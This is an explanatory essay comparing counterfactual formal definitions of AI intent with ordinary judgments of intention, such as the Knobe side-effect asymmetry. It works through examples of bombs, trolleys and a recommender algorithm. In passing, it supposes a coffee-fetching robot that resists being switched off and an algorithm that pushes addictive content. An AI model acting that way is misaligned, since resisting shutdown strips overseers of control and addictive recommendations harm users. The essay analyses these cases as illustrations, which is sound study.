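# Should Formal Definitions of AI Intent Match Ordinary Judgments of Intention?

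## What the counterfactual definitions of intent say

A formal definition of intent is a rule for working out which outcomes an agent intended, given what it believed, what it preferred and what else it could have done. Researchers in computer science and psychology have proposed several since 2015, mainly because other concepts depend on intent. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, include deception, manipulation, responsibility and blame among these concepts. People who have tried to apply them to machines have tended to do without a definition of intent. One group described a manipulative system as behaving "as if it were pursuing an incentive". Another defined lying for language models without mentioning intent, arguing that nobody had clearly defined the word for such models.

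Suppose an AI system runs a factory beside a river. It can reach its production target by an expensive process or a cheap one, and its world model predicts that waste from the cheap process will kill the fish downstream. It picks the cheap process and the fish die. It gains nothing from their deaths and would have made the same choice if the river had no fish. Did it intend to kill the fish?

Several formal definitions of intent are counterfactual. Under these definitions, an agent intended an outcome if another action would have been at least as good for the agent had that outcome been guaranteed anyway. Suppose a system chooses a cheaper process that it knows will kill fish. If the fish were going to die whatever the system did, it would have just as much reason to choose the cheaper process, so by this test it did not intend the deaths. If the savings were guaranteed whatever it did, it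 would have no reason to prefer that process, so it did intend the savings. The deaths are a side effect, an outcome that the agent foresees and causes but does not act in order to bring about.

### Three notions that share a word

Whether "no" is the right answer depends partly on which question someone is asking. *Intention* (Anscombe, 1957) introduces the subject under three headings: intention for the future, intention in acting, and intentional action. Someone who means to review a book next week but has not yet opened it has an intention for the future. Someone who pumps water to fill a cistern has an intention in acting, which is the purpose of what they are doing. Philosophers now usually call this the intention *with which* someone acts. Someone who fills the cistern, and not by accident, fills it intentionally.

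The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Intention* (2009) adapts a case from Anscombe in which a man is paid to pump water into a house's cistern. He learns that the water is poisonous and keeps pumping, though he has no wish to harm anyone. According to the entry, he poisons the household intentionally without intending to. If so, the case counts against what the philosopher Michael Bratman named the Simple View, which holds that nobody does a thing intentionally without intending to do it.

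The factory system is in the same position as the pumper. "Did it intend to kill the fish?" and "Did it kill the fish intentionally?" may have different answers, and a person who says it killed the fish intentionally has not contradicted a definition under which it did not intend to kill them. Ordinary judgments are what people without training in philosophy, law or AI say when asked whether an agent intended something or did it intentionally. Some of the gap between these judgments and formal definitions may come only from the difference between the two questions.

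AI research has its own older tradition, which starts from intentions about the future. *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (2026) still teaches Philip Cohen and Hector Levesque's 1990 account that intention is "choice with commitment". An agent that intends an outcome believes it possible, works out a way to reach it and tracks whether its attempts are succeeding. It need not intend every side effect it expects. For example, a person who goes to the fridge for a snack does not thereby intend that the next person find the food gone. So on this account, too, the factory system does not count as intending its side effect. But Ward and colleagues object that such frameworks usually treat intention as a primitive, which the modeller specifies at the start, and that they combine badly with systems that learn from data. Treating intention as a primitive does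 not help someone find out what an already trained system intends.

The counterfactual definitions concern the intention with which an agent acts. They have a precursor in the work of the philosopher Donald Davidson, who at first held that stating the intention with which someone acted just redescribes the action in terms of its reason, which consists of a want and a belief that the action will serve it. One can read the formal work as making this idea calculable by representing wants as a utility function and beliefs as a causal model.

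### Structural causal models

A structural causal model is a set of variables and equations saying how each depends on others, and people use it to work out what would have happened under a change. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Models* (2018) builds one for a gas grill:

- Gas level = Gas connected × Gas knob
- Flame = Gas level × Igniter
- Meat cooked = Flame × Meat on

The knob's position ranges from 0 (off) to 3 (high), and the meat's doneness from 0 (raw) to 3 (well done). The other inputs are 1 for yes and 0 for no. Four variables are exogenous, meaning their values come from outside the model: whether the gas is on, where the knob stands, whether someone has pressed the igniter, and whether there is meat on the grill. A full assignment of values to these variables is a *setting*. The equations determine the remaining variables, which are endogenous. With the gas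 on, the knob at 3, the igniter pressed and meat on the grill, the flame is at 3 and the meat comes out well done.

To find out what would have happened if the flame had been low, we replace the equation for Flame with "Flame = 1" and keep the other equations. Solving them again gives rare meat, but the gas level stays at 3 because changing the flame alters its effects but not its causes. Replacing an equation with a fixed value is called an *intervention*. In the test for intent, to "guarantee" an outcome means to set its variable by intervention. We then see which action the agent would prefer.

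To represent an agent, the modeller adds a variable for its action, a utility function that assigns a number to every complete outcome, and probabilities for whatever the agent is unsure about. The *expected utility* of an action is the average of the utilities it might lead to, each weighted by its probability. For example, an action with a 30 percent chance of a utility of 10, and otherwise a utility of 0, has an expected utility of 3. The definitions assume that the agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility.

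The model represents what the agent believes, whether or not the belief is true. An example from the philosopher Roderick Chisholm, which both main papers use, shows why. A man sets out to kill his uncle, becomes so agitated at the thought that he loses control of his car, and runs over a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He wanted his uncle dead and caused his death, but he believed the pedestrian was somebody else, and few people would say that he intended to kill his uncle by running over the pedestrian. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games*, Hammond, Fox and colleagues (2023) instead restate one of the definitions for several interacting agents, using a single model that all the agents share. They suggest that a shared model may suit an arbiter or a system's designer.

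A model-free reinforcement-learning agent learns from rewards which action to take in each situation, without predicting what the action will do. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) argues that such an agent can still intend outcomes, with an outside observer supplying the causal analysis that the agent cannot perform, but admits that this position seems contradictory. Taken literally, the definitions do not apply to such an agent, because it has no beliefs for the equations to represent.

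### The 2018 definition, with a bomb

*Inference of intention and permissibility in moral decision making* (Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues, 2015) introduced the forerunner of the counterfactual definitions. It aimed to explain how people judge trolley problems, in which a runaway trolley will kill several people unless someone diverts it towards fewer. It used influence diagrams, which are graphs that link decisions to outcomes and outcomes to utilities. *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018) adapted the idea to structural causal models.

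Under the first counterfactual definition, an agent intended an action if it performed the action, had at least one alternative, and could not expect more utility from any alternative. Davidson's climber lets go of the rope holding a companion because the thought of letting go has unnerved him. He has no alternative at that moment, so by this definition he does not intend to let go.

Intent is harder to define for outcomes. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner use an example to show why the natural first definition fails. Under that definition, an agent intended an outcome if it would have acted differently had its action made no difference to that outcome. In the example, Louis plants a bomb at the table where his cousin Rufus, who stands between him and an inheritance, is about to have lunch with Sibella. The version used here omits the original's penalty for going to jail and assumes that the bomb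 is certain to kill both of them and that neither will die otherwise.

In one version of the story, Rufus's death is worth 100 to Louis and Sibella's is worth nothing. Louis would have no reason to plant the bomb if it could not affect Rufus, but he would still plant it if it could not affect Sibella. By the simple test, he therefore intended Rufus's death and not Sibella's, which seems right.

Now suppose each death is worth 50 to Louis. If the bomb could not affect whether Rufus dies, Louis would still plant it to kill Sibella. If it could not affect whether Sibella dies, he would still plant it to kill Rufus. By the simple test, he intended neither death, even though he had no other reason to plant the bomb.

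The repair is to guarantee outcomes in groups and look for the smallest group that would remove the agent's reason to act. Planting the bomb is worth 100 to Louis in both versions of the story. The table gives what he would get by *not* planting it, depending on which outcomes are guaranteed.

| What happens whatever Louis does | No bomb, if only Rufus's death has value (100) | No bomb, if each death is worth 50 |
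|---|---|---|
| Nobody dies | 0 | 0 |
| Rufus dies | 100 | 50 |
| Sibella dies | 0 | 50 |
| Both die | 100 | 100 |

In the rows where the figure reaches 100, leaving the bomb at home is at least as good as planting it. When only Rufus's death has value, guaranteeing his death is enough to reach 100, and guaranteeing Sibella's as well adds nothing. When each death is worth 50, both must be guaranteed. The *minimal set* is the smallest set of outcomes whose guarantee would remove the agent's reason to act. Louis intends to affect whatever belongs to such a set, which is Rufus's fate in the first version and both fates in the second.

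In symbols, write $EU(a)$ for the expected utility of the action $a$ that the agent took. The agent *intends to affect* a set of variables $O$ by doing $a$ if there is a set $O'$ that contains $O$ and meets two conditions. The first is

$$EU(a) \le \max_{a' \in REF(a)} EU(a' \text{, with } O' \text{ held at the values it takes under } a)$$

and the second is that no smaller set contained in $O'$ satisfies the same inequality. $REF(a)$ is the *reference set*, the alternative actions with which one compares $a$. Louis has only one alternative, not planting the bomb, so for him the choice of reference set is trivial. If the agent is unsure what $a$ will lead to, the calculation holds $O'$ in each possible setting at the value that $a$ would produce in that setting, and then takes the average.

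*Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (Ashton, 2021) takes a case from the Law Commission for England and Wales that tests this definition. The owner of a plane plants a bomb on it to collect the insurance, knowing that everyone on board will die. Suppose the payment is worth 100, the alternative of an afternoon's shopping is worth 1, and the deaths are worth $k$, a negative number but not so large that the owner would give up the plan. Bombing the plane is then worth $100 + k$. If the payment were guaranteed, shopping would be worth 101, so the owner intended to affect the payment. If only the deaths were guaranteed, shopping would be worth $1 + k$, which is 99 less than bombing. No minimal set contains the deaths, because any set of guaranteed outcomes that makes shopping at least as good as bombing would still do so with the deaths removed. The explosion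 does count as intended, because guaranteeing it would also guarantee the payment. Under this definition, the owner intended the explosion and the payment but not the deaths, which is Ashton's reason for adding a second, legal category of intent alongside this one.

### Choosing the reference set

When the agent has more than two actions available, the choice of reference set matters, and the obvious choice of "everything else the agent could have done" gives the wrong result. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's example is Daniel, a philanthropist who values each school and each clinic he supports at 1 and subtracts 1 for the overhead of running any programme. One programme supports 5 schools and 4 clinics, for a total of 8. Another supports 2 schools and 5 clinics, for a total of 6. Doing nothing is worth 0. Daniel picks the first programme, and one would like to conclude that he meant to help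 both schools and clinics.

When the reference set contains both alternatives, the definition implies that Daniel intended to support only the schools. If 5 schools were certain to get support anyway, the rival programme would be worth 5 + 5 − 1 = 9, and Daniel would switch to it. The schools therefore form a minimal set by themselves. If 4 clinics were certain to get support anyway, no alternative would be worth more than 5, so he would not switch. This odd result disappears when doing nothing is the only alternative. Doing nothing would be worth 5 if the schools were guaranteed and 4 if the clinics were, and he gets 8 by acting. He would do as well by doing nothing only if both were guaranteed, which would give him 9 with no overhead to pay. The definition therefore implies that he intended to support both.

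Another of Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's examples counts against always comparing with doing nothing. An agent can save Tom and Jim but ruin a new pair of shoes, save George and keep the shoes clean, or do nothing. Each life saved is worth 10, the shoes are worth 10.5, and the trouble of any rescue subtracts 1. The agent saves George, since that option totals 9 and saving Tom and Jim totals 8.5. If the comparison is with doing nothing, the definition implies that he intended to save George, but not that he intended to spare his shoes. It implies both only if the reference set includes saving Tom and Jim. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner justify including that option by saying that the set may contain what society regards as the moral choice.

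This is a significant concession, because everything else in the definition concerns the agent's own beliefs and preferences, but here a social norm helps to decide what the agent intended. They acknowledge the worry that a free choice of reference set leaves room for ad hoc decisions, but reply that there are principled grounds for restricting it, because people often do compare an action with the default and checking every alternative may take too much computation. Both points are fair, but two modellers who agree on every fact about an agent can still reach different verdicts on its intentions because they compared its action with different alternatives.

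### From affecting a variable to bringing about a value

The 2018 definition distinguishes intending to affect a variable from intending a particular value of it. A surgeon who performs a risky operation as the patient's only chance intends to affect whether the patient survives, but if the patient dies, it would be absurd to conclude that the surgeon intended the death. Under the definition, an agent *intends to bring about* a particular value of a variable if it intends to affect that variable, it thinks its action might produce that value, and no other value it thinks its action might produce has a higher expected utility. The surgeon therefore intends the patient's survival and not the patient's death. If the bomb might not go off, Louis likewise intends that Rufus die and not that he live.

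The definition doesn't require the outcome to occur or even be likely. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner note that, by this definition, someone who buys a lottery ticket intends to win the top prize of $5,000,000, where an English speaker would more naturally say "hopes". Ashton questions the requirement that the intended value be the best one available, since an agent may be content with an outcome that is good enough. Ashton also points out that the definition needs utilities for combinations that could never happen. For example, the test for the plane's owner requires assigning a utility to an insurance payment with no explosion.

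The results also depend on which variables the modeller includes. In the *loop* version of the trolley problem, the side track curves back to the main one, and the trolley will stop short of the five people only because it hits a man on the loop. If the model has one variable for the trolley hitting him and another for his death, the definition implies that the person who pulls the lever intended to hit him but not to kill him, because the collision is enough to stop the trolley. If the model has only a variable for his death, the person intended to kill him. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider this coarser model appropriate when the agent cannot imagine the man surviving the collision. The choice of variables also matters for a student who studies to get good grades, which will lead to a job, when the grades and the job each have a utility of 10 and studying has a utility of -1. Guaranteeing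 the grades would also guarantee the job, so the grades form a minimal set alone and, by the definition, the student does not intend to get the job. Adding a variable for the student's pride in the grades restores the expected answer, that the student does intend to get the job, but a modeller would have to know that answer already to see that the variable was missing.

### The 2024 revision

Ward and colleagues keep the idea of a minimal set and apply it more finely. In plain words, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would have been just as good had it been guaranteed to cause that outcome too. Suppose Bob burns down his garage for the insurance, knowing that the fire will also destroy Alice's car. He intends to get the money but not to destroy the car, for the same reasons as in the factory example. The definition also covers the means to an end.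 A robot that sets out to fetch coffee intends to get the beans, run the machine and resist anyone who tries to switch it off first, because it would skip any of these steps that was already taken care of. Each is an instrumental goal, an outcome that an agent pursues because it helps to achieve something else.

The new element is that agents intend outcomes *in particular settings*. For example, a spy sends signals to enemy submarines to steer them into a minefield. The spy intentionally causes the submarines to go east when the mines are to the east, and west when the mines are to the west. Sometimes a signal does not arrive and a submarine picks its direction at random. If it picks the direction of the minefield, the spy gets the desired result but did not intentionally cause it, because the submarine would have gone that way whatever the spy had sent.

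The formal version speaks of policies, where a policy is a rule that takes the agent from what it observes to what it does. Suppose the agent follows policy $\pi$. It intentionally causes the outcome of a variable $O$ in setting $e$ if there is a set of variables $Y$ that includes $O$, and for each variable in $Y$ a set of settings, with $e$ among the settings for $O$, such that

$$E_{\pi}[U] \le E_{\hat{\pi}}[U \text{, with each variable in } Y \text{ held at its value under } \pi \text{, in its own settings only}]$$

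for some alternative policy $\hat{\pi}$ in the reference set, and such that one could not shrink $Y$ or any of the sets of settings without breaking the inequality. The minimality condition of 2018 removes idle variables. This one removes idle settings too.

Their running example is a recommender algorithm that earns a reward of 1 whenever a user watches. Half of users like comedy and half like drama, the algorithm knows which, and users will watch either the kind they like or something addictive. Always showing addictive content earns 1 every time, while always showing comedy earns 0.5 on average. If the drama-lovers were guaranteed to watch, the comedy policy would also earn 1, so under the definition an algorithm that always shows addictive content intentionally caused the drama-lovers to watch. It did not intentionally cause the comedy-lovers to watch, because they would have watched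 under the comedy policy anyway, but it did if the comparison is with always showing drama. If the only alternative in the reference set is to show each user what they like, the algorithm intended nothing by its choice, because that policy earns 1 without any guarantee. The choice of reference set matters as much here as it did for the philanthropist.

Ward and colleagues use a variant of this example to show two faults in the 2018 definition of intending to bring about a value. Suppose that some users fall asleep with the app running, which no recommendation can cause or prevent, and that a sleeping user is worth 2 to the algorithm and ordinary watching is worth 1. The algorithm intends to affect what users do, it regards a sleeping user as possible, and a sleeping user is the best possibility. The 2018 definition therefore implies that it intends to bring about sleeping users, even though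 it has no influence over whether they sleep. The definition also implies that the algorithm does not intend to bring about ordinary watching, because that is only second best, even though it chose its policy in order to get users to watch. Both faults come from the requirement that the value be the best one possible, the same clause that troubled Ashton.

The 2024 definition has no such clause. In settings where the user falls asleep, the outcome is the same under every policy, so guaranteeing it changes nothing and minimality removes those settings. Ward and colleagues generalise this into a theorem that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, then in the agent's own model of the world its decision is an actual cause of that outcome. Actual causation refines the simple counterfactual idea, set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Counterfactual Theories of Causation* (2001),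 that one event causes another if the second would not have happened without the first. Suppose Suzy throws a rock and breaks a bottle, but Billy would have thrown if she had not. The simple idea does not count Suzy's throw as a cause, because the bottle would have broken anyway. Actual causation lets us hold fixed the fact that Billy did not throw. The bottle would then have survived without Suzy's throw, so her throw counts as a cause.

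The proof is by contradiction. Suppose the agent intentionally caused an outcome in some setting, and the alternative policy would have led to the same outcome there. Guaranteeing the outcome in that setting would then make no difference, so the setting could be left out, which contradicts the requirement that the set of settings be minimal. The alternative must therefore have led to a different outcome. This is more than the theorem needs, because it shows that the outcome depended on the decision in the plain sense, with nothing held fixed. It also follows that an agent does not intentionally cause anything it believes would have happened under every policy available to it. If Suzy knows that Billy is waiting, she does not intentionally break the bottle, even if she wants it broken.

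A related result shows that a diagram alone can rule out some intentions. If an agent intentionally causes an outcome, a chain of causes must run from its decision to the outcome, and from the outcome to something that gives the agent utility. At the factory, the chain from the choice of process stops at the fish, because nothing the system values depends on them. Such a chain is not enough for intention, however. The deaths on the plane lower the owner's utility, but the owner did not intend them.

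Ward and colleagues' test for intent is whether the agent would have chosen differently if the outcome were going to occur regardless. *Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI* (2026) uses this test to keep accidental misleading out of its definition of deception, and applies it to the design of an algorithm as well as to single acts. Ward and colleagues also give a version that infers intent from changes in behaviour, for systems whose beliefs nobody can inspect. *Identifying Intended Effects with Causal Models* (2024) proposes a different condition, that if an effect of an action had not been intended, the action would not have happened. For example, someone who did not mean to heat the water would not have lit the stove under the pan. Because this condition itself refers to intended effects, it describes what to look for in the data but does not explain intention in other terms,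 which the definitions built on utility try to do.

### Two standards for a definition

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner think their definition captures significant aspects of how people use the word "intends", at least when actions have fairly certain results, and Ward and colleagues present theirs as capturing the common-sense concept. Both claims concern descriptive adequacy, which is how well a definition predicts people's judgments, so they can be tested by asking people. Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues compared their 2015 model with people's judgments of intention in trolley cases. Support for the 2018 and 2024 definitions comes mostly from the authors' own sense of what one would say about Louis, Daniel or Bob.

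A definition can also be justified by its usefulness. Ward and colleagues prove that the causal chain their definition requires is the same one that marks an instrumental control incentive, an existing formal notion of an instrumental goal. That result is useful to anyone worried about a coffee robot that resists being switched off, whether or not the definition matches the way people talk. Ashton wants a definition that a court could apply. Philosophers use the term "conceptual engineering" for assessing and revising a concept by how well it serves a purpose rather than how well it fits present usage.

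If most people say the factory system intended to kill the fish, then the counterfactual definition predicts their judgment wrongly. But an engineer can still correctly conclude from the definition that the system would not take any extra steps to kill fish that would otherwise live.

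## Where the definitions and ordinary judgments disagree

The factory system that knowingly kills fish has a human counterpart in the company chairman from the best-known experiment on ordinary judgments of intention. In *Intentional action and side effects in ordinary language* (2003), the philosopher Joshua Knobe told 78 people in a Manhattan park a story about this chairman. A vice-president tells the chairman that a new programme will raise profits and will also harm the environment. The chairman replies that he doesn't care at all about harming the environment and just wants to make as much profit as he can. The company starts the programme, which harms the environment.

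Knobe randomly assigned each person to read either this story or the same story with "help" in place of "harm". Of those who read about harm, 82 percent said the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, while only 23 percent of those who read about help said he helped it intentionally.

### Harmful side effects

Under the counterfactual definitions, the chairman intended neither the harm in one story nor the help in the other. Suppose the profit is worth 10 to him and the state of the environment is worth 0, since he says he doesn't care about it. Starting the programme is then worth 10 and declining it is worth 0. If the profit were guaranteed, declining would be worth 10 too, so the profit forms a minimal set by itself and he intended it. If only the harm were guaranteed, declining would still be worth 0 and he would still want the programme. The harm therefore belongs to no minimal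 set, and he did not intend it. Replacing the harm with help changes none of these numbers, so he did not intend the help either.

The definitions therefore match the judgments of about three-quarters of Knobe's respondents in the help case and fewer than one in five in the harm case. People tend to call harmful side effects intentional and helpful ones unintentional, a pattern known as the *side-effect asymmetry* or the Knobe effect.

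The asymmetry also appears outside business. In a second experiment, Knobe told 42 people about a lieutenant who wants to control a hill and orders a squad to the top, saying he doesn't care what happens to the soldiers. In one version, the move puts the soldiers in the enemy's line of fire, and 77 percent said he put them there intentionally. In the other, the move takes them out of the line of fire, and 30 percent said he did so intentionally.

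The Knobe effect is not limited to people surveyed in a park. Schmidt-Petri, Labarca-Pinto and Schröder (2026), in *Quantifying the Knobe effect*, put a German translation of the chairman's story to a random sample of 2,295 people in Germany. They found that 90.5 percent called the harm intentional and 7.5 percent called the help intentional, a wider gap than in nearly all earlier studies. Díaz, Viciana and Gomila (2017), in *Cold Side-Effect Effect*, asked 141 people to answer on a scale from 1 to 7 instead of yes or no. The median answer was 7 for the harm and 1 for the help.

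People do not seem to have a general tendency to call bad outcomes intentional. In *Investigating conceptions of intentional action by analyzing participant generated scenarios*, Skulmowski, Bunge and colleagues (2015) asked people to make up their own examples. The unintentional actions they described mostly had bad outcomes, and the intentional ones more often had good outcomes, especially for the person acting. The formal definitions conflict with ordinary judgments in a narrower class of cases, in which someone foresees a harm and goes ahead anyway. Skulmowski and colleagues also doubt that the chairman's story tells us much about everyday judgments. Few executives would announce that they care only about money, and people may take a story less seriously if it seems odd. Repeating the story with more people cannot answer this objection, and Knobe's story about a lieutenant has the same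 problem, because the lieutenant is just as blunt as the chairman.

Both definitions deliberately leave out side effects, but neither paper presents this as a departure from ordinary judgment. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner added the requirement of minimality partly so that an unfortunate by-product would not count as intended. Ward and colleagues say that they mean to capture direct intent, the legal term for acting in order to bring about a result. Lawyers also recognise oblique intent, which covers some side effects.

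Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner account for a moral difference between the two stories in their measures of blame and praise, rather than in their definition of intention. In their system, an agent can be blameworthy for an outcome it did not intend, but it gets praise only for outcomes it intended. The degree of blame depends on how much the action raised the probability of the outcome compared with an alternative, and it is lower if the alternative would have been more burdensome. If the chairman could have declined the programme without trouble, he gets the maximum blame of 1 for the harm and no praise for the help.

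This is close to how people respond. On a scale from 0 to 6, Knobe's respondents gave the chairman and the lieutenant an average of 4.8 for blame and 1.4 for praise. People can also blame the chairman while denying that he did the harm intentionally. The Germans who denied it still gave him an average of 3.7 for blame on a scale from 1 to 6, compared with 5.3 among those who called the harm intentional. So a formal system can reproduce much of the moral reaction to the chairman without counting the harm as intended, but it will still get Knobe's question about intentional harm wrong.

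The formal verdicts on harm and help match only because the chairman is completely indifferent to the environment. Suppose he mildly likes it, and values helping it at 3 and harming it at −3. In the harm story, the programme is now worth 7 to him, and declining it with the profit guaranteed would be worth 10, so he intended only the profit. In the help story, the programme is worth 13, and declining it would be as good only if both the profit and the help were guaranteed, so he intended both. Under the definition, he therefore intends the help but not the harm, which is the reverse of the asymmetry in Knobe's results. This shows that the definition's verdicts depend on what the agent values, not on what the person judging him values. It is not a second conflict with the answers of Knobe's respondents, because they judged an indifferent chairman.

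The verdict on the help also changes if running the programme takes some effort. Suppose the effort lowers the programme's value to this chairman by 4. In the help story, running the programme is then worth 9, and declining it with the profit guaranteed is worth 10. Guaranteeing the profit is now enough by itself to remove his reason to act, so the help no longer counts as intended, even though he likes the environment as much as before. It's hard to see why a little extra effort should change whether he meant to help.

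Ward and colleagues use the case of Bob's garage fire to show that their definition fits common sense, concluding that Bob destroyed Alice's car unintentionally. But Bob, like the chairman, acts for money, foresees the damage and goes ahead. If people judge him as they judge the chairman, most will say that he destroyed the car intentionally. This is an extrapolation, since Ward and colleagues report no survey of the case, but the lieutenant's story suggests that the asymmetry carries over to quite different settings.

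Part of the disagreement comes from the wording. Ward and colleagues say they are defining the intention *with which* an agent acts, which they distinguish from intentional action. Yet their formal definition uses the phrase "intentionally causes", and they describe the loss of Alice's car as "unintentional". Knobe's respondents apply these words differently.

### "Intention" and "intentionally"

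Knobe then tested whether the choice of word matters. In *Intention, Intentional Action and Moral Considerations*, he gave the chairman's story to another 63 people in a Manhattan park. He asked some whether the chairman harmed or helped the environment *intentionally*, and others whether it was his *intention* to harm or help it.

| Percentage answering yes | Harm | Help |
|---|---|---|
| Did he do it intentionally? | 87 | 20 |
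| Was it his intention to do it? | 29 | 0 |

Most people, then, think that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally but had no intention to harm it. Knobe and Burra (2006), in *The Folk Concepts of Intention and Intentional Action*, report that this gap grew rather than shrank when the philosopher McCann put both questions on the same questionnaire. In that version, 80 percent said that the chairman harmed the environment intentionally, and 12 percent said that it was his intention.

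Asking about the chairman's intention removes most of the disagreement with the formal definitions. Under those definitions he did not intend the harm, so everyone who answers yes disagrees with them. The share answering yes fell from 87 to 29 percent in Knobe's experiment and from 80 to 12 percent in McCann's.

Morality may still have some influence on the answers after the change of word, since 29 percent said it was his intention to harm and nobody said it was his intention to help. But Knobe's sample sizes imply that the 29 percent was five people out of 17, too few to tell how strong the remaining influence is.

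Skulmowski and colleagues mention another experiment that supports the same conclusion. When people could choose among several descriptions, the vast majority thought it most accurate to say that the chairman *knowingly* harmed the environment, and only a few preferred "intentionally". The formal definitions are compatible with "knowingly", because the chairman's model of the world includes the harm.

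There is some evidence that the asymmetry doesn't depend only on the word "intentionally". Knobe asked 77 people how right it sounded to say that the chairman harmed (or helped) the environment "in order to increase profits". On a scale from -3 to +3, the average was +0.6 for harm and -1 for help. Knobe reasoned that we explain only intentional actions in this way. For example, we wouldn't say that someone who tripped on the way to get a beer tripped in order to get it. So people seem to regard the harm as something the chairman did intentionally even when they don't have to use the word. But this isn't evidence that they think harm was his purpose, because the sentence they rated gives profit as the purpose, as the definitions do.

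When nothing moral is at stake, people usually give similar answers about whether someone *intended* to do something and whether she did it *intentionally*. Mele, Nadelhoffer and Khoudary (2021), in *Folk psychology and proximal intentions*, asked 197 people to rate statements about everyday actions from 1 (strongly disagree) to 7 (strongly agree). In one story, Beth slams on the brakes to avoid a dog, and her lunch falls off the front seat. The average rating was 5.9 for the statement that she intended to slam on the brakes and 6.3 for the statement that she did it intentionally. For making her lunch fall, the averages were 1.5 and 1.6.

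The formal definitions agree with both pairs of answers. Beth preferred braking to hitting the dog, and she would have braked just as hard if her lunch had been bound to fall anyway. But she may not have had time to think about her lunch, so the case is an easier test than the chairman's.

These findings support Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner more than Ward and colleagues. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner claim to capture important parts of how people use "intends", and most people don't think it was the chairman's intention to harm the environment. Ward and colleagues could make nearly the same claim if they replaced "intentionally causes" with "intends to cause". Their mathematics wouldn't change, and their verdict on Bob would probably match what most people say when asked about his intention.

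### Means and closely tied results

In the looped trolley case, where hitting the man is what saves the five, whether his death counts as intended under the formal definitions depends on whether the model has a separate variable for it. If each of the five lives saved is worth 1 and the man's death is worth -1, pulling the lever is worth 4 and leaving it alone is worth 0.

Suppose the model has separate variables for the collision and the man's death, and the collision causes both his death and the trolley's stopping. If the collision were guaranteed, leaving the lever alone would also be worth 4, so the agent intended the collision. If only the death were guaranteed, leaving the lever alone would be worth -1, because his dying of another cause would not stop the trolley. The death adds nothing to any minimal set, so the agent did not intend it. Now suppose the model has only one variable,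 the man's death, which stops the trolley. If the death were guaranteed, leaving the lever alone would be worth 4, so the agent intended it.

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's rule for choosing between the models depends on whether the agent can imagine the man surviving. Two people could pull the same lever for the same reason, both certain that the man will die, even though only one of them can imagine him surviving the collision. By the definition, only the person who can't imagine it intended to kill him. Ordinary observers probably wouldn't judge their intentions differently.

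Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner cite a finding that people typically judge pulling the lever less permissible in the loop case than in the case where the side track leads away. That judgment is about permissibility, and it fits either model. People might disapprove because they think the agent means to kill the man, or because the agent uses him as a buffer, which both models can accommodate.

The definition gives a firmer answer when the agent has something to gain from the death itself. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner consider a man on an ordinary side track who is planning to blow up ten other people. Someone who pulls the lever now has two reasons to do so, and by the definition intends both to save the five and to kill the man. The factory case is similarly easy, because no sensible model would make the savings depend on the deaths. The choice of variables causes trouble mainly when it is hard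 to tell what the agent needs from the harm it does.

### Unlikely outcomes

Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner admit that their definition sounds wrong when success is unlikely. They note that people would normally say a lottery buyer hopes to win, and they give the similar example of a doctor who operates on a cancer patient with only a 30 percent chance of complete remission. The doctor hopes to cure the patient, but it seems strange to say that the doctor intends to.

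Research on how people use these verbs supports their doubt. Malle and Knobe (2001), in *The Distinction between Desire and Intention*, collected about 400 uses of "intend", "plan", "decide", "want", "wish" and "hope" from a database of published text. What people intended, planned or decided concerned themselves in 98 percent of cases, compared with 63 percent for what they wanted, wished or hoped. Things people intended, planned or decided were also rated as more within their control. On a scale from -2 to +2, average ratings ranged from 0.94 to 1.46 for the intention verbs and from -0.28 to 0.24 for the desire verbs.

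Doubt about success also makes people less likely to choose verbs like "intend". Malle and Knobe asked students to fill in the missing verb in a teacher's promise to return some papers the next day. When the teacher began with "Seriously", 80 percent chose "plan", "intend" or "decide", but 47 percent did when the teacher began by saying that it might not work, and "hope" became the most popular choice.

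But the disagreement depends on which phrase we are trying to match. Malle and Knobe discuss the sentence "She bought a ticket with the intention of winning the jackpot". They argue that "with the intention of" names a goal here, and that we shouldn't infer from it that she *intended* to win. The counterfactual definitions are about the intention with which someone acts, so the formal verdict is right as an account of the buyer's goal and wrong only as an account of the verb "intend".

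Ward and colleagues deliberately allow unlikely outcomes to count as intended. They adopt a condition from Ashton's list for a legal definition, that an intended result must be foreseeable but need not be likely. Otherwise people could attempt crimes with impunity whenever success was unlikely. An assassin who fires from a great distance should not escape a finding of intent just because the shot was difficult.

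Knobe and Burra use a similar assassin to show that ordinary usage is more complicated. If he thinks he will almost certainly miss, it sounds a bit odd to say that he has formed an intention to shoot the president, but if he succeeds, we would surely say that he shot the president intentionally. Here "intentionally causes" fits the formal verdict better than "intends" does, which is the opposite of the chairman case.

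By Ward and colleagues' definition, someone who buys a winning lottery ticket can count as having intentionally caused the win, but hardly anyone would say that she won the lottery intentionally. Skill may explain part of the difference. Skulmowski and colleagues describe earlier work by Malle and Knobe in which people seemed to require skill before calling an action intentional, and later work in which Knobe found that people tend to drop this requirement when the action is immoral. The formal definitions don't require skill, so they are closer to ordinary judgments about the assassin than about the lottery winner.

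The lottery example has a further problem when the ticket is a bad bet. Suppose a ticket costs $2 and gives one chance in ten million of winning $5,000,000. The average winnings are 50 cents, so someone who cares only about money and values every dollar equally does better by not buying. The minimal set is then empty, because not buying is better even with no outcome guaranteed. The definition therefore implies that the buyer intended nothing by buying the ticket. To conclude that she intended to win, we have to suppose that the prize is worth far more to her than its face value, or find some other way to make the ticket a good bet.

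The definitions also disagree with ordinary judgments whenever an agent knowingly takes a worse option. A smoker might light a cigarette while believing that, all things considered, it would be better not to. Under the 2018 definition, she does not intend to light it, because an intended action must be at least as good as every alternative. Most people would presumably say that she does. The definitions avoid such cases by assuming that agents always choose what they value most. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that it is unclear how far a similar assumption holds for language models.

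### Accidents that fulfil a wish

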